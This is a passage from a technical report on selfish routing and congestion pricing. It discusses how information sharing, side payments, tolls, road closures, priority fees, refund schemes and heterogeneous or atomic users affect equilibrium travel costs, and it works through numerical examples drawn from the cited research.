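In general, the equilibrium share in the middle three ranges is (b_L − Δc)/(b_H + b_L). In all five ranges between the extremes, the optimal share solves

V′(x) = Δc + 2b_H·x − 2b_L·(1 − x)

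which says that the information gained from one more user on H equals the extra marginal social cost of sending them there.

When L users pay, each pays x*·D·(1 − x)/(1 − x*), where x is the actual share on H. This is the constant-cost function with D in place of c_H. When H users pay, D is negative and each L user receives x·|D| under the formula in the appendix, which is equivalent to charging a fixed toll on H and sharing the revenue equally among all users. With constant costs, such a toll would leave users indifferent between all splits, but with linear costs it keeps them at the optimum.

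In the example, the planner needs payments when the gap is nonzero but less than 50 minutes in either direction. With constant costs the limit is 20 minutes, and only five of the seven ranges remain, because the two next to the middle are empty when the slopes are zero. Beyond 20 minutes, the information a user could bring back from H isn't worth the trip. With linear costs, the trip also reduces congestion on the other route, so it can be worthwhile at a much larger gap.

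When the slopes are equal, users of the route that is shorter when empty pay the others. If they differ, the payment can go the other way, because congestion and information may then require opposite corrections.

Suppose that L has a slope of 15 and H a slope of 5, and that H takes 2 minutes longer than L when both are empty. At equilibrium 65 per cent of users take H, because L slows down so quickly as it fills. To minimise travel time alone, the planner would put 70 per cent on H and charge L users. But H already has more than half the users, so moving more there would reduce the information collected. When both travel time and information count, the best share on H is 60 per cent. L then takes 6 minutes and H takes 5, so H users must pay L users to maintain this split.

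For these slopes the two corrections cancel at a gap of 3.33 minutes, which is the value of Δã. If the slopes are swapped, Δã is −3.33. Li and colleagues correctly write that Δã is positive when b_L is above b_H and zero when the two are equal, but they also give zero when b_L is below b_H, which must be a misprint for "negative". With a gap of zero and a steeper H, fewer than half the users take H at equilibrium, and moving some more there would add information without a first-order increase in travel time, so the gap must be negative for the equilibrium to be optimal.

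### Does the welfare ratio stay above one half?

Li and colleagues state that the worst welfare ratio without payments is still 1/2 under linear costs, with a proof analogous to the one for constant costs. The running example contradicts this, because its ratio is about 0.09. At equilibrium the information is worth 12.78 minutes and the trip costs 12.5, so welfare is 0.28. At the optimum the information is worth 14.8 and the average trip costs 11.8, so welfare is 3.0.

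The proof for constant costs relies on the equilibrium having no travel cost. Everyone takes L, which costs nothing, so welfare equals the value of the information from one route. With linear costs, users at equilibrium lose time to congestion, and this loss can offset almost all of the information's value. The optimum still has at most twice the information, but doubling the information can raise welfare many times over if travel costs offset most of the original value.

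The ratio of equilibrium to optimal welfare can be arbitrarily close to zero. If a unit of information is worth 19.6 minutes instead of 20, welfare is 0.02 at equilibrium and 2.70 at the optimum. Everyone still gains slightly by taking part, so the example doesn't require forcing anyone to travel. If the information is worth a little less, the equilibrium payoff becomes negative, and users would stay at home unless they had another reason to travel.

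The example also contradicts the worst case of 1/2 that Li and colleagues state for content restriction. Hiding information from L users would move some of them to H, but both groups would then get the payoff of an H user. That payoff falls as more people join H, because the extra congestion there outweighs the extra information. Hiding information from H users also lowers payoffs, so the planner does best to hide nothing, and the ratio stays at 0.09.

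With equal users and linear costs, side payments still achieve the social optimum when users also collect shared information. In the example, every user's payoff rises from 0.28 to 3.0.

The ratio is an unreliable measure here because it depends on what else the trip is worth. If reaching the destination is worth another 10 minutes to everyone, welfare is 10.28 at equilibrium and 13 at the optimum, and the ratio rises to 0.79. The loss is 2.72 minutes either way, more than three times the loss of 0.83 minutes in the same game without information. The loss is larger because users who avoid H now ignore both the delay they cause on L and the information they could collect on H.

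### When users learn about the roads themselves

So far, information is useful to people but doesn't affect which route they prefer. Li and colleagues also consider repeated trips on which old information gradually goes out of date. In that model, costs are constant and users take L every day. If information never went out of date, they would eventually know everything about L and nothing about H.

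Later work covers information about the roads themselves, which does affect route choice. *Recommending Paths* (2018) models a platform that chooses between a route with a known cost and one with an uncertain cost.

In models of this kind, the uncertain route's cost depends on outside causes such as the weather, not on who uses it. Selfish users try the route too rarely, because whoever tries it bears the cost while later travellers get most of the benefit.

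*To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, by Hongbo Li (not the Yunpeng Li of the earlier model) and Lingjie Duan (2025), adds congestion. Users arrive one at a time, and each adds to the delay of later users. One route is safe, and the others switch between good and bad conditions that only people who take them can observe. Users now make two kinds of mistake. They avoid a risky route that looks bad, although someone should check whether it has improved, and they crowd onto one that looks good, which slows down those who follow.

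The first mistake can greatly increase total cost. Suppose that both routes currently take equally long and that the risky one is expected to stay as it is. No selfish user ever tries the risky route, but a planner would send someone to find out whether it had cleared, to help later users. If a user arrives in every period and each period's costs count 95 per cent as much as the previous period's, total cost can be at least 20 times the optimum. Hiding all traffic information can be even worse, since users may then keep taking a usually good route while it is badly jammed. Li and Duan propose recommending the best route to every user but revealing current travel times only to users who would otherwise take a risky route when the safe one is best. This keeps total cost within twice the optimum.

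*Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2024) gives a second model, in which many users arrive together and each adds one unit to the cost of their route. When two routes are in use, selfish users split between them by the same formula as in this report's linear game, with both slopes equal to one. Sharing all information can then lead to a cost more than twice the optimum. Hiding the information from one group and giving the other group randomised recommendations keeps the cost below 5/4 of the optimum.

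The third model, from Li and Duan (2024), in *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games*, has the same people travel every day and remember what they saw. There is one route with a fixed part that never changes and N routes whose fixed part varies, and every route has a slope of one. Both full sharing and full hiding can be arbitrarily bad. Randomised recommendations that depend on each user's history bring the worst ratio down to 1 + 1/(4N + 3), or 8/7 when N is 1, and no other scheme that uses only information can do better. (The abstract prints a 9 in place of the second 1, apparently by mistake.)

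That remaining loss is the same size as one in the ordinary linear game, where the worst ratio for two routes was 4(b_H + b_L)/(4b_H + 3b_L). N parallel routes of slope one act together like a single route of slope 1/N, and setting b_L = 1/N and b_H = 1 gives (4N + 4)/(4N + 3), which equals 1 + 1/(4N + 3). The match suggests that good recommendations can remove the loss from poor learning but not the loss from ordinary congestion.

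Payments could remove that second loss, at least in a single round of the game. Li and Duan avoid them because navigation apps seldom charge their users, billing is complicated, and a scheme without payments balances its budget automatically.

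## When the money is not returned, refunds, and closing a road

Balanced side payments leave nobody worse off because all the money goes back to users. If the planner in the example keeps the proceeds of the 5-minute toll on L, each user's travel time and toll add up to 15 minutes, compared with 12.5 without the toll. The average user saves 0.83 minutes of travel but pays a toll worth 3.33 minutes.

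A user's burden is travel time plus unreturned payments. With a toll of t on L alone, everyone's burden is 12.5 + t/2 as long as some users stay on L. Every such toll therefore makes users worse off, even the one that produces the social optimum. With constant costs, a toll of up to 10 on L changes nobody's route and adds its full amount to the burden.

A city that spends the toll money on something its drivers value in effect gives them a partial refund. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, study cases where refunds are impractical or the charge is something nobody receives, such as delay. A barrier that held every car on L for 5 minutes would steer traffic as well as the toll does, but those minutes would be lost.

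### Marginal-cost tolls feel like doubled traffic

With linear costs, marginal-cost tolls that are not returned never lower the total burden on any network. A user who pays these tolls bears each road's marginal social cost at the optimum, which by the doubling rule equals the road's cost without tolls if demand doubled. In the example, these tolls leave everyone with a burden of 20 minutes at demand 1, the same as the journey time without tolls at demand 2.

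It remains to show that doubling the traffic cannot make journeys quicker overall. Let M(s) be the lowest value of Beckmann's sum when all demands are multiplied by s. M is convex, because averaging the traffic patterns for two levels of demand gives a pattern for the level halfway between, and its sum is no higher than the average of the two sums. The slope of M at s is the total, over all origin and destination pairs, of present demand times equilibrium travel time at s. At s = 1 this is the total travel time without tolls, and at s = 2 it is the total burden with tolls. The slope of a convex function never falls, so the burden with tolls is at least as large as the total travel time without them.

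Cole and colleagues proved the result for networks with one origin and one destination, using Hall's 1978 theorem that equilibrium cost never falls as demand grows. In such networks everyone bears the same cost, so nobody gains from the tolls. Their proof also covers costs of the form c + b·f^p, where f is the road's traffic, if p is the same on every road.

With several origins and destinations, some users can gain even though the total burden rises. Take the three towns described earlier, where the direct road from A to C costs 90 plus its traffic. Let 60 people go from A to B, 5 from B to C and 20 from A to C. Without tolls, 15 of the 20 go through B, and going from B to C costs 20. Marginal-cost tolls move all 20 to the direct road, and the burden from B to C falls to 10, half of it toll. The burden rises from 75 to 120 for people going from A to B, and from 95 to 130 for people going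 from A to C.

Tolls can also leave travellers no better or worse off. In Pigou's network at demand 1, a toll of 1/2 on the congestible route keeps everyone's burden at 1. The average journey becomes a quarter shorter, but the planner collects the whole saving in tolls.

### Braess's network

Some tolls do lower the burden, because nobody ends up paying them. The standard example comes from a 1968 paper by Dietrich Braess. Two routes join a start to a destination. Each consists of a congestible road, whose cost equals its traffic, and a road that always costs 1. The congestible road comes first on one route and last on the other. A road with zero cost connects the halfway points, so a user can take both congestible roads and avoid both constant ones.

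At a demand of 1, everyone takes this shortcut. Each congestible road then carries all the traffic and costs 1, so the journey costs 2, and neither original route is better. If the shortcut closes, half the users take each original route and the journey costs 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. Opening the shortcut makes everyone's journey a third longer. It lengthens journeys at every demand between 2/3 and 2. Below 2/3 it shortens them, and from 2 upwards nobody uses it.

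A toll of 1/2 on the middle road also brings the cost down to 1.5, and it collects nothing. Marginal-cost tolls produce the same traffic by charging 1/2 on each congestible road, but then everyone pays, and travel costs plus tolls add up to 2 again.

By the rule for linear costs described earlier, a toll of 1/2 on the middle road gives the optimum at every demand. The tolls plus half the fixed parts add up to 1/2 along each original route. The shortcut has no fixed parts, so its toll must be 1/2 to give the same total. The introduction to Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues' paper gives this toll as 1, which disagrees with their own theorem and must be a slip. A toll of 1 would keep everyone off the middle road at every demand, just as closing it would.

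| Demand | Open, no toll | Closed | Toll of 1/2, returned | Toll of 1/2, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3/4 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3/2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

*Average burden per user in Braess's network, with four ways of treating the middle road.*

If the planner returns the money, the toll is at least as good as the alternatives at every demand. If the planner does not return it, the best choice is to leave the road open and free when demand is below 2/3 and to close it when demand is between 2/3 and 2.

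The same introduction gives a numerical example of the earlier warning that tolls set for heavy traffic can do harm in this network. A planner expects a demand of 1 and charges 1 on each congestible road, but demand turns out to be 1/2, and the travel cost is 1.25 instead of 1. However, the marginal-cost tolls for a demand of 1 are 1/2 on each road. They make the total toll on the shortcut route 1/2 higher than on the other routes, which is the right difference at every demand, so they do no harm. Tolls of 1 are the marginal-cost tolls for a demand of 2. The warning holds, but in this example the planner would have to expect four times the actual demand.

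### No toll does better than closing roads

The pattern in the table is general. Cole and colleagues proved that on any network with linear costs, one origin and one destination, closing the right roads lowers the burden at least as much as the best tolls do.

If some network had tolls that lowered the burden more than any closure, there would be a smallest such network. Every road in it would carry traffic, since removing an unused road would give a smaller example. Among the best sets of tolls for this network, the proof uses one with the smallest sum and varies a single positive toll. While every road stays in use, the equilibrium solves a system of linear equations, so the burden changes at a constant rate as that toll varies. Lowering the toll slightly must raise the burden, since otherwise tolls with a smaller sum would do as well. Raising it slightly must then lower the burden, which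 contradicts the assumption that the tolls were the best.

Tolls can reduce the burden by a factor of at most 4/3, because at best they turn the equilibrium into the optimum without anybody paying, and the equilibrium cost is never more than 4/3 of the optimal cost. Braess's network reaches this limit, with a cost of 2 at equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum.

Finding the roads to close is computationally hard. Cole and colleagues take an arbitrary network of free one-way roads and add two entrances and two exits with the costs of Braess's network. If the free roads contain two separate paths, one from each entrance to its own exit, closing the other free roads gives a burden of 1.5. If every such pair of paths meets somewhere, no set of tolls gets the burden below 2. Deciding whether the separate paths exist is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come closer to the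 best tolls than a factor of 4/3, which charging no tolls already achieves.

### Tolls are stronger when costs curve

When costs aren't linear, a toll can work even if no road closure does. The smallest case in the paper uses Braess's layout with a demand of 2. Each congestible road costs nothing up to a traffic of 1.5, and its cost rises to 1 at a traffic of 2. Each of the other two original roads costs 1 up to a traffic of 0.5, and 2 as soon as traffic is noticeably higher.

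With every road open, all users take the shortcut and bear 2. If the middle road closes, one unit of traffic takes each original route, which overloads the roads whose delay used to be 1, and everyone still bears 2. Closing any other road is no better. A toll of 1 on the middle road leaves one unit of traffic on the shortcut and sends half a unit along each original route, so no road is overloaded. Users of the shortcut pay 1 and lose no time, while the others pay nothing and lose 1 in time, so everyone bears 1.

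The toll works here because it moves only some of the users, while a closure moves all of them. In a network with n junctions, tolls can lower the burden by a factor of n/2 (rounded down) more than any closure can, and no toll can lower it by more than that factor compared with leaving the network alone. But these examples require costs that rise almost in steps. Cole and colleagues left open whether tolls can beat closures when costs follow ordinary convex curves, such as the fourth-power formula.

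### Charges that start above a threshold

So far the tolls have been fixed amounts. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, let the charge on a route depend on its traffic. They count every charge as a cost to users and look for one set of charges that works for any demand. Their results are for parallel routes.

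On parallel routes, charges that change smoothly with traffic cannot lower users' total cost, including the charge. After any such charges, at least one route in use carries at least as much traffic as before, so its users bear at least the old equilibrium cost. Users of the other routes bear the same total.

This argument does not apply to a charge that jumps at a threshold, because the routes in use no longer need to cost the same. In the example, suppose everybody on L must pay a charge of 6 minutes, but only when more than two-thirds of a unit of traffic uses it. At demand 1, two-thirds of users take L at 10 minutes and one-third take H at 15. Anyone who moved from H to L would push L over the threshold and face a cost of 16 minutes, so nobody moves. The average is 11.67 minutes, the optimum, and nobody pays the charge.

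The charge causes problems when demand changes. As demand grows past 1, the extra users take H until its cost reaches 16, at a demand of about 1.07. Beyond that, users start taking L and trigger the charge. The average burden then jumps from 12.25 to 16, compared with 13 if there were no charge.

Christodoulou and colleagues therefore use such charges sparingly. In their simplest scheme for two routes, the planner does nothing unless L's slope is more than four times H's. If it is, the planner makes the charge on L prohibitive above the traffic level at which the optimum first starts to use H, so all further traffic goes to H. In Pigou's network this caps traffic on the congestible route at 1/2, which gives the optimum at every demand. At demand 1, users bear an average cost of 3/4, compared with 1 under any fixed toll that leaves some users on the congestible route.

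The factor of four keeps the ratio of equilibrium to optimal cost at or below 5/4, instead of 4/3, whether or not the planner caps L. Without a cap, the ratio can reach 4(b_H + b_L)/(4b_H + 3b_L), as shown earlier, which is 5/4 when b_L is four times b_H and lower when the slopes are closer. With a cap, too much traffic ends up on H at high demand, and the ratio approaches 1 + b_H/b_L, which is below 5/4 when b_L is more than four times b_H.

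A more refined scheme raises the cost of L to a fixed level when its traffic is between a lower and an upper limit, and leaves the cost unchanged outside that range so that L can fill up again when demand is high. This lowers the worst-case ratio to between 1.191 and 1.192. No scheme can do better if each route's charge depends only on that route's own traffic and the cost including the charge never falls as traffic rises. With more than two parallel routes, thresholds still keep the worst case below 4/3, but Christodoulou and colleagues left the question open for general networks. These charges are unnecessary in the running example, where equal slopes keep the ratio from exceeding 8/7.

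They suggest that a planner could implement the scheme with a speed limit that applies above the threshold, or by admitting only a set number of vehicles per minute. But limiting admissions could create a queue that cancels the gain. In the example, users on H would queue for L as long as the wait was under 5 minutes, and a standing queue of 5 minutes would bring everyone's burden to 15, the same as an unreturned toll. To keep the gain, the planner would have to turn people away without letting them wait, for instance by drawing lots for places on L.

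### Paying to go first

Making payments optional doesn't necessarily solve the problem of unreturned money. Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026), in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, study a scheme in which users of any road may pay a fee to travel ahead of those who don't. They prove that with linear costs, if the fee on each road equals the marginal-cost toll at the optimum, then traffic at every equilibrium is optimal. But users can end up paying as much in fees as they would in tolls.

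In their model, users go through a road one after another, and a road's cost is the average delay. On L at the optimum the average is 10 minutes, so the first users hardly wait and the last wait 20. The fee on L is 10 minutes. If nobody else pays, a user who pays goes straight to the front and saves 10 minutes on average, so the fee is just worth paying. With more traffic, paying is worth it for everybody, so they all pay and nobody gets ahead. The burden on L, delay plus fee, therefore jumps from 10 to 20 minutes as its traffic passes two-thirds, and this jump keeps the split at the optimum.

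On H, where the fee is 5, the burden jumps from 15 to 20 as traffic passes one-third, so the two routes can balance at any burden from 15 to 20. At 15, half of the users on L pay and nobody on H does. At 20, everyone pays, as under full marginal-cost tolls. Users bore only 12.5 before the scheme, so even the best case is as bad for them as the unreturned toll of 5 on L. Payment is voluntary, but users who refuse must wait behind those who pay.

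A priority fee also can't close a road, because users can still travel in the regular lane however high the fee is. In Braess's network at demand 1, the optimal fees are 1/2 on each congestible road. To keep users off the shortcut, each of these roads must cost 1, which happens only if everybody pays. The burden stays at 2, although closing the middle road would cut it to 1.5.

The fee must also suit each road. Li, Skopalik and Uetz built parallel routes that consist of 1, 2, 4, 8 or more short roads in a row, next to one route with a constant cost. The right fee per road halves each time the number of roads in a route doubles, so a single fee for every road suits only one or two of the routes. As they add more routes, total travel time under the best single fee approaches 4/3 of the optimum, which is no better than with no fee.

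### Refunds that leave no group worse off

The remaining remedy is to give the money back. When users are all alike, an equal refund is enough, as the balanced side payment showed. When some value time more than others, a toll that is not returned can help some users and hurt others. Suppose half the users in the example value a minute at $1 and the other half at $3. Without a toll, the 12.5-minute journey costs them $12.50 and $37.50 respectively. A $5 toll on L sends a third of all users to H, all from the group that values time less. Each member of that group now bears a cost of $15, which is $2.50 more than before, while each member of the other group bears $35, which is $2.50 less.

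Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2023), in *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes*, prove that refunds can fix this if the tolls reduce the total cost of travel time, with each person's time weighted by how much they value it. There is then a way to refund exactly the money collected that leaves no group worse off than before the tolls. Groups may differ in their value of time, income, origin and destination. Everyone pays the same toll on a given road, and each member of a group gets the same refund whichever route they take.

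The proof starts from the total burden, which is the cost of time plus any tolls collected. The tolls collected therefore equal the rise in the total burden plus the fall in the cost of time. The planner first gives each group the amount by which its burden has risen, or takes back the amount by which it has fallen. The money left over equals the value of the time saved, and the planner can share it out in any way.

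In the example, the toll collects $3.33 per user on average. Before refunds, the gains and losses of the two groups cancel, so the time saved is also worth $3.33 per user. To share this gain equally, the planner refunds $5.83 to people who value time less and $0.83 to the others, which leaves everyone $3.33 better off than without the toll. Refunding $3.33 to everyone would also leave nobody worse off here, and the planner wouldn't need to know which group each person is in. Jalota and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Eliasson that when all users share an origin and destination, some tolls with equal refunds make everyone better off.

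With group refunds, one scheme achieves both the lowest total cost of time and the lowest inequality of income after travel costs among all schemes that leave no group worse off. This is possible because lower travel costs leave more money to distribute once the planner has compensated everyone. To minimize the Gini coefficient, the planner should give this surplus to the poorest group until it catches up with the next poorest, then to both together, and so on.

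However, refunds can't always undo the inequality that travel itself causes. In another example, rich and poor users travel on separate roads, and the poor have the slower journey. A refund can't move money from one group to the other without making someone worse off, so travel takes a larger share of poor people's incomes whatever the planner does.

Group refunds are difficult in practice because the planner must know each user's value of time, income and journey, which people would have a reason to misreport. The theorem also takes the number of travellers as fixed, so it doesn't cover people whom a refund persuades to drive. Jalota and colleagues add that a government may want the money for something else, such as public transport, and that if it collects the tolls but doesn't pay the refunds, people on low incomes will be worse off.

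### Tolls by income in the San Francisco Bay Area

A planner can also protect poorer users by charging them less. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity*, tested this in a model of the freeways around San Francisco Bay, with 17 junctions representing the main towns. Travel time on each freeway grows with the fourth power of traffic, and they fitted the curves to detector readings from the first half of 2019. They sorted commuters into three income groups and estimated that these groups value an hour at $10, $30 and $70.

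At the time, drivers paid $7 to cross any of five bridges in one direction. That is worth 42 minutes of travel to the lowest group and 6 minutes to the highest. In the model, the toll makes total travel time slightly longer than it would be with no tolls. The toll is the same on all five bridges, although the roads east of the bay are much more crowded than those to the west, and some drivers would relieve the crowding by crossing. All the schemes that Maheshwari and colleagues designed leave the Golden Gate Bridge free, so that drivers from the north-east have a reason to go round that way.

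Without tolls, total travel time is only 1.04 times the minimum, so even perfect routing could cut it by no more than about 4 per cent. Most drivers' burden therefore depends mainly on how much they pay.

Maheshwari and colleagues compared uniform tolls with tolls that differ by income, applying each to every road or to only some. All four schemes gave less total travel time than the $7 toll, and both kinds of toll reached the minimum when every road could be tolled. But the uniform tolls collected the most money and were the only ones that did not lower the burden of every income group compared with the $7 toll. The tolls by income lowered the burden of every group and raised slightly more revenue than the $7 toll.

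These results come from a model, not a trial. The model assumes that the number of commuters doesn't change and that the authority can charge by income. The second assumption is fairly plausible, since California, Virginia and New York already have toll relief programmes that an authority could extend.

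## Where the standard toll fails: unequal users and few users

The marginal-cost toll and the half-gap toll both assume that all users trade money for time at the same rate and that each user is a negligible part of the traffic. If either assumption is false, a toll that produces the optimum in the standard model can miss it, and in some networks it makes journeys longer than they would be without a toll.

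### The marginal user sets the toll

A user's sensitivity is the number of minutes that a dollar is worth to them. Someone who values a minute at $1 has a sensitivity of 1, and someone who values it at $3 has a sensitivity of 1/3. In the previous section's example, with half the users of each kind, a $5 toll on L produced the best split because everyone who moved to H had a sensitivity of 1, so the toll was worth 5 minutes to them.

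Suppose instead that only a fifth of users value a minute at $1 and everyone else values it at $3. The first group all take H, but the best split needs a third of users there. The toll is worth only 1.67 minutes to the others, so the share on H rises only to 2/9. The average journey then takes 12.04 minutes, against 11.67 at the optimum. To reach the optimum, the planner must charge $15, which is worth 5 minutes to the users who value a minute at $3. If everybody valued a minute at $1, a $15 toll would put two-thirds of users on H and the average journey would take 15 minutes, compared with 12.5 without a toll.

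The toll must be set for the marginal user, who is indifferent between the routes. If users are ranked from most to least sensitive, those at the top take H, and the toll must be worth 5 minutes to the user a third of the way down. The average sensitivity is a poor guide. If half the users have a sensitivity of 1/2 and half have 3/2, the average is 1, but a $5 toll puts 42 per cent of users on H rather than a third.

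When users value time differently, the right toll also depends on demand, so one half-gap toll can no longer suit every demand. Suppose that 40 per cent of users value a minute at $1 and the rest at $3. At a demand of 1, the best split puts a third of users on H, so the marginal user is in the $1 group and the right toll is $5. At a demand of 2, the best split puts 42 per cent on H, so the marginal user is in the $3 group and the right toll is $15.

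A planner who knows the mix of users can still reach the optimum by setting one fixed toll per road for everyone. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, proved that such tolls exist on any network with one origin and one destination, as long as every user cares at least a little about money. Earlier extensions of marginal-cost pricing to unequal users charged different people different amounts on the same road, so the toll collector needed to know each driver's type.

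Their proof uses a rule that continuously adjusts any set of tolls towards a better one. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of tolls unchanged, and the hard part is to show that these tolls are optimal. The proof does not show how to find them. When there are finitely many types of user and costs are convex, however, Cole and colleagues also give an efficient way to compute optimal tolls and to pick the optimal set that costs users least.

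The condition that everyone cares about money is necessary. If employers paid the tolls of four-fifths of the users in the running example, no toll could put more than a fifth of users on H.

### Tolls for an unknown mix

Now suppose the planner knows only that a dollar is worth between 1 and 10 minutes to each user, so users value their time at $6 to $60 an hour. Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2019) use this range for their numerical results in *Utilizing Information Optimally to Influence Distributed Network Routing*. In the running example, the fixed toll with the best guarantee is about $0.91 on L. With this toll, the share on H could be from 20 to 47 per cent.

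A toll that rises with traffic does better. Let each route charge k dollars for every minute of delay that a user imposes on others. This is the marginal-cost toll multiplied by a scale factor k. A user with sensitivity s on a route carrying y units of traffic then bears

c + (1 + k·s)·b·y

If k·s is 1, users count congestion twice, as they should. Less sensitive users give it too little weight and more sensitive users too much. The error is limited because even extremely sensitive users would only split evenly between the routes, whereas a high fixed toll could send all of them to H.

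| Toll in the running example | Share on H if all have sensitivity 1 | Share on H if all have sensitivity 10 | Longest possible average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.17 | 12.50 |
| Fixed, $0.91 on L | 0.20 | 0.47 | 12.22 |
| Marginal-cost, k = 0.226 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 12.00 |
| Marginal-cost, k = 0.316 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 11.89 |
| $1 per minute of marginal social cost | 0.28 | 0.33 | 11.76 |

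*Average journeys in minutes; any mix of sensitivities between 1 and 10 gives a share between the two shown.*

The factor 0.226 comes from a formula by Ferguson and colleagues for a planner who knows the range of sensitivities but nothing about the two parallel routes except that their costs are linear. It balances two dangers:

- Everyone may have a sensitivity of 1, so that the toll is too weak. The worst network then has one route whose cost equals its traffic and another with a constant cost of 1.23. Nobody leaves the congestible route, although the best split would send 39 per cent of users away.
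- Everyone may have a sensitivity of 10, so that the toll is too strong. The worst network then has a constant route that costs 2.35. Everyone belongs on the congestible route and would take it without a toll, but the toll drives 28 per cent of users onto the slow one.

In both cases the average cost is 1.176 times the optimum, compared with a worst case of 4/3 without tolls. A larger k would make the second case worse, and a smaller k would make the first worse.

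### What more information is worth

Ferguson and colleagues also calculated how the guarantee improves when the planner knows more.

| What the planner knows | Worst ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|
| Range of sensitivities | 1.176 |
| Range and average sensitivity | 1.139 |
| Range and network | 1.09 |
| Range, average sensitivity and network | 1.05 |

*Two parallel routes with linear costs, scaled marginal-cost tolls, sensitivities from 1 to 10. The last two figures are upper bounds.*

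In the worst case, a planner gains more from knowing the network than from knowing the average sensitivity. A planner who knows the routes in the running example would choose k = 0.316, the best scale factor for that network, and the ratio could not exceed 1.02. The planner can infer little about the marginal user from the average unless it is close to one end of the range. If it is exactly at one end, all users must be alike, so the planner can reach the optimum. Ferguson and colleagues prove these figures only for two parallel routes and leave open whether some other form of toll would do better when the planner knows the network.

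A planner who can charge large tolls needs to know even less. Brown and Marden, in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*, propose charging each road's marginal social cost, c + 2b·y, multiplied by a factor κ. They proved that as κ grows, total travel time approaches the optimum on any network and for any mix of users whose sensitivities stay above some positive minimum. When the toll is very large, everyone chooses routes almost entirely by the toll, which is proportional to the marginal social cost.

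In the running example with κ = 1, this toll keeps the average journey below 11.8 minutes (last row of the first table). But it charges about $20 on either route for a journey of about 12 minutes, and the most sensitive users consider $20 equivalent to 200 minutes. Tolls this high are hard to imagine on a real road, even if the planner refunds the money. Brown and Marden therefore also derived the best tolls under a cap, for parallel routes with linear costs that all carry traffic when there are no tolls. The guarantee improves steadily as the cap rises, so a planner who knows little about users can make up for it by charging more.

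### Networks where tolls do harm

On parallel routes, a marginal-cost toll never lengthens the average journey if the planner sets k low enough that even the most sensitive users give congestion at most twice its normal weight. Brown and Marden proved this in their 2019 paper and identified every toll with this property among those that depend only on a road's own cost and traffic. With sensitivities from 1 to 10, the condition limits k to 0.1, which raises the worst ratio to the optimum from 1.176 to 1.25.

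On more complicated networks there is no safe choice. In one example, Braess's network runs alongside a separate road that always takes 3 minutes, and two units of traffic make the trip. Without tolls, half the traffic takes each of the two original routes, nobody uses the shortcut, and every journey takes 2 minutes, which is optimal.

Now suppose marginal-cost tolls are charged, but half the users ignore them and the other half count each unit of toll as a minute. The users who ignore tolls all take the shortcut, which uses both tolled roads and still takes 2 minutes. The others would pay a toll of 1 on either original route, so a 2-minute journey would count as 3 minutes to them. The untolled separate road also takes 3 minutes, so they may as well use it. Total travel time rises from 4 to 5 and nobody's journey gets shorter, because the users who ignore tolls fill the space left by those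 who respond to them.

Brown and Marden proved that this problem is unavoidable if each road's toll depends only on that road's cost and traffic, and some users may care almost nothing about money. Under those conditions, any toll rule that improves the worst case over all networks must lengthen journeys on some network. Their result on very large tolls is consistent with this because it requires a minimum sensitivity. A planner can avoid the harm by studying the whole network, but loses the main advantage of marginal-cost tolls, which is that each road's toll can be set without information about the rest of the network.

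### Users who value the trip differently

Users can also differ in how much they want to travel, or where. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) models users who value several destinations differently, with staying at home as one of the destinations. In this model, marginal-cost tolls still make the social optimum an equilibrium, provided that everyone trades money for time at the same rate. If roads also have hard capacities, each full road needs an additional charge.

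In one of the paper's examples with linear costs, put in minutes, 9,000 travellers choose between two towns. The road to the first takes 33 minutes plus 6 for every thousand travellers, and the road to the second takes 4 minutes for every thousand. Each traveller values being in each town at 0 to 3 minutes, and all combinations of the two values are equally common. Without tolls, the 500 people who prefer the first town by at least 2 minutes go there in 36 minutes, and the other 8,500 go to the second in 34.

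At the optimum, 2,000 people go to the first town and 7,000 to the second, and the average journey falls from 34.1 to 31.8 minutes. The marginal-cost tolls are equivalent to 12 and 28 minutes, so travel time plus toll is 57 minutes for the first town and 56 for the second. The 2,000 people who prefer the first town by at least 1 minute now go there. The planner did not need to know who preferred which town. A preference adds a fixed amount to a user's payoff but does not change how the user weighs a toll against a minute of travel.

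### When each user is a large part of the traffic

The rest of this section returns to identical users, but now with only a few of them. Computer scientists call this an atomic game. Examples include a few delivery firms that each send one convoy, and a few large data transfers that must each follow a single path through a network. A user who considers switching routes must now count the delay that their own arrival would cause on the new one.

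Suppose the running example has only three drivers, each of whom adds 5 minutes to the route they take. If all three take L, each travels for 15 minutes. A driver who moved to H would also travel for 15 minutes, so nobody gains by moving. If two take L and one takes H, the journeys take 10, 10 and 15 minutes. The driver on H would still travel for 15 minutes after moving to L, so this is an equilibrium too. The average journey takes 15 minutes in the first equilibrium and 11.67 minutes in the second, which is the optimum. With a large crowd of drivers, there is a single equilibrium, with an average of 12.5 minutes.

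With n equal drivers, the share on H at equilibrium can be any multiple of 1/n within 1/(2n) of 1/6. With a thousand drivers, the difference from 1/6 is too small to matter on these two routes.

### The worst case of 5/2

In networks with linear costs, the worst ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost rises from 4/3 to 5/2 when users are few and of equal size. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein proved this in 2005 in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved it independently. If users differ in size, the worst ratio is 2.618.

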